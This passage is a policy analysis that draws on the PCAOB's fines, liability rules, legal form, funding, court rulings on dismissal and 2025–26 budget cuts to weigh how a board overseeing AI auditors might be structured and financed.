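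A fine must be large enough to make a bad audit unprofitable. If an auditor gains *g* by giving way to a client, and the board detects and punishes this with probability *p*, the fine must be at least *g*/*p*. Suppose giving way preserves a contract worth $600,000. The PCAOB inspects about one audit in twenty at the largest firms, so even if inspectors caught every fault in those audits, the fine would have to be $12 million. If an AI board inspected every audit and caught four faults in five, $750,000 would be enough. Frequent inspection therefore lets a board set fines low enough that a small organisation might survive them.

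A fine based on fees works less well for nonprofits. A nonprofit evaluator may charge nothing and yield to the developer only to keep its access to the developer's models, so its fine would be zero. The board could instead base the fine on the cost of the audit, and let a small evaluator spend the money on repeating its tests. A large consulting firm should face a higher maximum fine, because it may accept a loss on one audit to win much larger contracts from the same developer.

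### What lawsuits change

The PCAOB can rely on modest fines partly because auditors also fear lawsuits. In 2019 PwC paid $335 million to settle a claim over its audits of Colonial Bank, which had failed after a huge fraud. That is about three times the total of all fines the PCAOB had imposed by the end of 2025.

If auditors were immune from lawsuits, as IVOs largely would be under the FRONTIER Act, the board would have to replace the pressure that lawsuits create. It would need higher fines for dishonesty and enough investigators to examine every serious incident, since victims' lawyers would not. It might also need to order payments to people harmed by a falsified report, which the PCAOB leaves to the courts.

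Under full liability, an auditor that expects a lawsuit will contest every finding, because an admission could cost it far more than the board's penalty. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits this problem by keeping papers prepared for PCAOB inspections and investigations out of civil lawsuits. An AI board could adopt the same rule for its working papers and still publish its conclusions.

Lawmakers could also make immunity depend on the auditor's conduct. An auditor that followed the board's standards would be protected from claims over a disaster nobody could reasonably have foreseen. If the board found that an auditor had invented results or recklessly ignored evidence, the auditor would lose its protection for that audit. This would give the board a severe penalty short of closing the auditor, although the first large claim might still close a small nonprofit without insurance.

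## Legal form, funding and political control

An oversight board's powers are of little use if the people who appoint and fund it do not want them used. The PCAOB brought very few cases in the year after the SEC replaced the PCAOB's chair in July 2025, although Congress had not changed the board's powers. A board for AI auditors would be open to the same political pressure, and a few companies would probably supply most of its money.

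### A private corporation with public powers

The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, it is not a government agency and its staff are not federal employees. But the SEC appoints its five members, after consulting the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary. The SEC also approves its rules and budget, and can change the penalties the board imposes.

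The membership rules are meant to bring in knowledge of auditing without handing the board to the profession. Exactly two members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them is the chair, he or she must have been out of practice for at least five years. Members work full-time, may take no money from an accounting firm except a fixed pension, and may serve no more than two five-year terms. Their terms end in different years, so the SEC would normally replace them one at a time.

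The corporate form also frees the board from government pay scales. The Act allows salaries comparable to those in the private sector, because experienced auditors would have to take a large pay cut to join an ordinary agency. From 2009 to 2025 the chair earned $672,676 a year and the other members $546,891 (Soyoung Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*), compared with $400,000 for the president of the United States.

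### Who pays for the PCAOB

Audit firms pay the PCAOB only registration and annual fees. Most of its money comes from the companies they audit, through an "accounting support fee". The U.S. Code sets each listed company's share in proportion to its average market value over the year:

share = total fee × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies)

Broker-dealers pay in proportion to their net capital. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, listed companies worth $75 million or less, investment funds worth $500 million or less, and broker-dealers with net capital of $5 million or less generally pay nothing.

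Listed companies and funds owe $280.3 million of the $306.0 million fee for 2026, and broker-dealers owe the other $25.7 million (Soyoung Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). A company with 1 per cent of the combined market value would owe about $2.8 million. Christina Ho, the former board member, writes for the Cato Institute that more than 8,400 companies pay, which makes the average about $33,000.

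An audit firm therefore cannot cut off the board's income in response to a bad inspection report. Congress does not vote on the fee each year either, so the board did not depend on new federal funding during the 43-day government shutdown of 2025. The shutdown did, however, delay the SEC's review of the board's next budget. The board also gains no money by imposing heavier fines, because the law reserves fine revenue for accounting students' scholarships.

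But the board's finances are partly tied to the government's. By law, the fee is not public money, yet the White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) puts the amount withheld this year at $20.6 million, or 5.7 per cent of the budget. The board gets the money back the following year.

### Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB

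Congress originally made it hard to dismiss PCAOB members. The SEC could remove one only after a hearing and for good cause, such as wilfully breaking the law or failing without excuse to enforce it. The president could, it was thought, remove an SEC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president who considered a board member incompetent therefore could not dismiss that member, or dismiss the commissioners merely for disagreeing with that assessment.

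Beckstead and Watts, a small accounting firm in Nevada, challenged this arrangement after PCAOB inspectors criticised its audits and the board opened a formal investigation. The firm sued together with the Free Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit it belonged to. They argued that the board's members held executive power without answering to the president, to whom the Constitution gives that power.

The Supreme Court, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), ruled by five votes to four that two layers of protection from removal were unconstitutional. It reasoned partly that voters cannot tell whom to blame for a bad decision if nobody they elected controls the official who made it. The Court removed only the board members' own protection, which allowed the SEC to dismiss them at will. The rest of the Act stayed in force, and the board otherwise carried on as before.

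Both sides had accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever the Act called it. Making an AI board a nonprofit corporation would therefore not be enough to protect it from presidential control if the government appointed its members and gave it power to punish.

SEC chairmen from both parties have since changed the board's leadership. In June 2021, under a Democratic chairman, the SEC dismissed William Duhnke, who had led the board since 2018. Four years later, a Republican chairman asked Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, to resign.

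### Later rulings on dismissals and fines

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) largely removed the other layer of protection. President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, without claiming they had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld his right to do so by six votes to three, and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected the heads of independent agencies. The ruling concerned only the Federal Trade Commission, but its reasoning covers any agency that, like the SEC, makes binding rules, brings cases and imposes penalties. A president can therefore very probably dismiss SEC commissioners who refuse to dismiss a member of the PCAOB.

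Whether the president could dismiss that member directly is still unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide this in *Slaughter* for officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. On the same day as that ruling, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history, and a new AI board could hardly claim a similar one.

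The Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power, so Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, slightly overstates the change when he concludes that every agency but the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, suggests that these bodies probably include boards that only investigate and publish reports, such as the Chemical Safety Board.

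Congress could use this opening by splitting an AI board in two. A protected inspectorate would read the auditors' files and publish its findings, and a government department would decide on penalties. The president could then stop the penalties but not the reports. However, the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. An inspectorate that forces auditors to open their files might be doing that, so Congress would risk the courts later removing the protection.

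Congress can also regulate how a board makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Such rules can stop a board from working, as happened in January 2025 when Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board and left it with too few members to decide cases. A safer rule would require four votes out of five to weaken a standard, but only three to strengthen one.

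In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people the SEC accuses of securities fraud are entitled to a jury if it seeks a fine, so the SEC can no longer fine them for fraud through its own judges. The lawsuit against the PCAOB's hearings applies the same argument to accountants. Its success may depend on whether a court thinks breaking an auditing standard resembles the wrongs that juries have traditionally judged.

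Falsifying test results is much like ordinary fraud, so an AI board would probably need a jury trial before it could fine an auditor for it. *Jarkesy* was decided largely on the ground that the SEC sought money as punishment, so suspending an auditor's registration is less likely to require a jury. The law could let the board suspend auditors itself but require it to seek large fines in federal court. This would make fines slower without delaying action to protect the public.

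### The events of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee drafted a bill to abolish the PCAOB and its fee. The SEC would have taken over the board's work within a year and could have offered the board's staff jobs on the same terms as the best-paid SEC employees in similar roles (The Accountant, 2025). Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had called for merging the board into the SEC, as Bramwell (2025) noted in *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*.

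The House passed the plan to abolish the board in May, as part of Trump's tax bill. The Senate was considering the bill under a procedure that lets budget measures pass by a simple majority. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, advised that the plan did not qualify, and the Senate dropped it.

The SEC could already change the board without Congress. The day after Williams resigned in July, Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said he expected the SEC to consider the members' pay when it reviewed the board's 2026 budget. He had objected to the board's salaries in 2007, when he was an SEC commissioner. On 19 December the board, under acting chair George Botic, voted unanimously to cut its members' pay and its budget.

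| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Accounting support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | about $317,000 | −42% |
| Staff at end of year | 864 | 817 (planned) | −5% |

The fee for 2025 comes from the SEC (2024), and the other figures come from Soyoung Ho's two articles. The budget cut was milder than it looks, because the board was already spending about 6 per cent less than its 2025 budget allowed. The members' pay cuts save only about $1.3 million of the $37.6 million and will mainly affect who is willing to serve. Atkins said the cuts brought pay closer to "the ethos of public service", according to CFO Dive (2026).

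Before the board voted, the SEC gave it general guidance on the budget, reviewed a first draft and responded with a formal letter. The SEC's order also directs the board to meet quarterly with SEC staff during 2026 and to send written updates. The budget has proved an effective way to influence the board as a whole, although the Supreme Court dismissed it in 2010 as a poor way to control individual members.

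The SEC approved the budget on 22 January 2026. On 30 January it appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair, along with three new members. These appointments filled four of the five seats in one day, despite the staggered terms. *PCAOB swears in new board member* (Hagy, 2026) reports that Kyle Hauptman took the oath as a member at the SEC in August.

In March the SEC began recruiting for the SOX Group, its own team for investigating auditors. *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator* (Soyoung Ho, 2026) reports that the group is to coordinate enforcement between the SEC and the PCAOB. The group gives the SEC some of the capacity that the failed bill would have transferred to it.

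Later in the year the board softened its quality control standard and began to redesign its inspections. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. The investor advocate had issued the 2023 warning about proof-of-reserves reports.

### How independent the board should be

Christina Ho thinks the board has had too little supervision. She writes that its budget grew by about 40 per cent in four years, until it exceeded that of the federal agency that regulates the whole derivatives market. At the December meeting she said the board had underspent its budget by an average of over 7 per cent since 2018, which she took as evidence that its budgets were padded. Atkins shares some of her concern and says the support fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it, according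 to King & Spalding (2026).

Ho also objects to the chair serving as the board's chief executive. Only the chair can call a meeting, so the chair can keep the other members from discussing a subject. A report the SEC commissioned in 2021 found that the other members' authority had been unclear since the board began.

She would prefer that Congress move the board's work into the SEC within three years. Failing that, she would have the board hire a separate chief executive, let any member call a meeting, and ask a group of accountants without conflicts of interest to draft some of its standards. Even with that condition, the proposal would return some of the drafting to the profession that wrote the old interim standards.

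Ho's criticism of the chair's role is persuasive, and a new AI board could separate the two jobs from the start at the cost of one salary. Her claim that the PCAOB has "essentially unlimited funding" is much weaker, because the SEC cut the fee by 18 per cent as soon as it had a chairman who wanted to. Earlier commissions also supervised the funding, but made a political choice to approve the increases because they agreed with them.

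The board's defenders emphasise its expertise. In April 2025 Williams said that the inspections required by law take at least 480 experienced staff, who average 22 years in the field and together speak 33 languages. She doubted that the SEC could hire them. The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, many of which allow inspections only under agreements that took years to negotiate. None of the agreements lets the PCAOB transfer its rights to the SEC, so a merger could have reopened negotiations with China. Kara Stein, who sat on the board with Ho, defended private-sector pay as essential for overseeing a complex profession.

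Williams was defending her own organisation, but her point about the agreements is hard to rebut. It also applies to any plan to start an AI board inside one agency and move it later, because developers and foreign governments would have to agree to the board's access again.

These are good arguments for a separate organisation, but they do not show that it should be free of political control. The PCAOB survived as a separate body in 2025 but still changed direction within months. Some political control is also desirable. If an AI board suspended the only competent evaluator of biological risks for a trivial reason, someone who answers to voters should be able to reverse the decision.

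Congress cannot easily protect an AI board's members from dismissal, but it can set a legal minimum number of inspections and a deadline for publishing each report. New leaders could still make the inspections more lenient, but they could not quietly stop them. The PCAOB's record in 2025 suggests that this is a more practical kind of protection. Its enforcement nearly stopped under new leadership, but its staff still inspected 780 audits. One likely reason is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets how often the PCAOB must inspect each firm but lets it decide which enforcement cases to bring.

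### Four forms for an AI board

Lawmakers could copy the PCAOB's form, create an office in the Commerce Department, let the industry run a supervised self-regulatory body, or leave the work to a state agency.

| Form | Speed | Pay | Dismissal by the president | Capture by the industry | Classified material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB-style corporation | About nine months once Congress acts | Near private-sector levels, if its supervisor agrees | Indirect, through the supervising agency | Moderate; the law can limit industry members | Needs a federal sponsor |
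| Commerce Department office | Fast, if it uses existing staff | Federal scale, with some exceptions | Direct | Moderate; officials may want jobs with developers | Easiest |
| Self-regulatory body | Fastest, if developers agree | Whatever its members will pay | None, if it is truly private | High | Needs a federal sponsor |
| State agency | Depends on the state | State scale | None | Moderate; large employers have influence | Hardest |

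**Speed.** Congress gave the PCAOB 270 days after the Act was signed to organise itself, and let the Treasury advance money for its first year. The board met the deadline even though its first chairman, William Webster, resigned within three weeks of his appointment. An office in the Commerce Department could begin sooner because the department already tests AI models. Developers could set up a self-regulatory body without a new law, as Hassabis hoped to do this year. California passed its registry law quickly but gave its agency more than two years to build the registry.

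**Pay.** An AI board would have to compete for staff with companies that often pay senior researchers more than $1 million a year. The ordinary federal scale stops just below $200,000. The PCAOB budgets about $334,000 per post, including benefits, and a similar budget might attract mid-career specialists who care about the work. But a law that permits high salaries does not guarantee them. In the 2026 cuts, Atkins halved the PCAOB chair's pay without new legislation.

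**Dismissal.** The president can dismiss the head of a Commerce office at any time. A PCAOB-style board adds one step, which might delay a dismissal and make it more public. The president cannot dismiss the head of a state agency, but Congress can override state law, as the FRONTIER Act would do for many audit requirements. The president also cannot directly dismiss the leaders of a private self-regulatory body, but a government agency must supervise the body closely if the law gives it power over companies that never agreed to join. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision.

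A self-regulatory body is the most exposed to industry capture because its members pay for it and usually help to choose its leaders. The danger would be worse in AI than in the securities industry because the few frontier developers could agree among themselves on how much inspection they wanted, whereas FINRA has thousands of member firms with different interests. A PCAOB-style law could copy the limit on accountants by reserving only two board seats for people who had worked for AI developers or auditors. It could also bar board members from owning shares in either.

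**Classified material.** Some evidence about nuclear or biological weapons is secret, and so are the models that intelligence agencies use. Federal employees can obtain clearances and work in secure buildings. A private organisation needs a federal agency to sponsor it, approve its premises and arrange clearances for its staff. That could take many months and would give the government some influence over the board's choice of inspectors. State inspectors would face the same requirements and might find no federal agency willing to sponsor them.

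A PCAOB-style corporation seems the best of the four forms for most of the work, because the quality of inspections depends heavily on hiring. It could borrow a few inspectors with security clearances from the Commerce Department to read the secret parts of a file and tell the board whether the auditor's conclusion followed from the evidence. The board would have to trust their summary, but it would know which parts its own inspectors had not seen.

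This choice depends on Congress, which has not acted. Illinois will require audits from 2028 in any case. The state could set up a small inspection office of its own in the meantime, and could fine a dishonest auditor without worrying about *Jarkesy*, because the federal right to a jury in civil cases does not apply in state proceedings. (Illinois's own constitution protects jury trials too, so its lawyers would still need to check.)

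### Ten developers and $50 million

The PCAOB's total budget comes to about $443,000 per post. At that rate, $50 million a year would support an AI board of about 110 people. That should be ample for 20 or 30 audits a year, even if specialists cost twice as much and the number of posts fell to about 65. If ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay

$50 million ÷ 10 = $5 million

Any of the ten developers could afford the $5 million fee, which would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion. But the board would depend heavily on each of them. If one stopped paying, the board would lose 10 per cent of its income, equivalent to about 11 posts. If the other nine made up the difference, each would owe $556,000 more. By comparison, if an average company stopped paying the PCAOB, the other 8,400 would each owe about $4 more.

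Equal shares would also be unfair to the smaller developers. If the board instead charged in proportion to revenue from AI, a company with 40 per cent of the total would pay $20 million. If that company dropped out, the remaining nine would have to pay two-thirds more on average to cover the budget. Market value, which the PCAOB uses, would be an even worse basis, because Google's parent company is worth a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI and would pay a very large share of the budget.

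A large payer could put pressure on the board without threatening it openly. It could challenge the fee in court, delay payment during the case, or tell Congress that the board was wasteful. It could also reorganise so that its AI business fell below the legal threshold. A listed company with an average PCAOB bill of $33,000 has little reason to do any of this, and would spend more on lawyers than it could save. The board's staff would also know which developer paid for a fifth or more of their salaries, and some might hesitate to criticise an auditor that the developer liked.

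The PCAOB's fee is spread unevenly across the many companies that pay it. A company with 5 per cent of their combined market value would owe $14 million. But that is only about 5 per cent of what companies pay in total, and the largest companies have no particular reason to act together against the board.

The law could reduce the danger by making the fee compulsory, as it is for the PCAOB, and by having the Treasury collect it a year in advance. A developer that wanted to punish the board would then have to wait at least a year for any effect. The law should also let the board keep a reserve equal to a year's spending. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits the PCAOB's fee to its budgeted costs, which is reasonable with thousands of payers. The same limit would put an AI board at risk of a shortfall whenever one developer failed or merged with another.

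Lawmakers could also charge the banks, hospitals and software companies that build products on frontier models, since they would benefit from reliable audits much as investors do. If 2,000 large business users paid half the budget, each would owe $12,500 on average, and the ten developers would owe $2.5 million each. Collecting the money would be harder, because no public list of such users exists, but developers already bill these customers and could add the charge to their invoices. The board would then depend on developers to pass on the money and report their sales honestly, so the law should let the board check their records.
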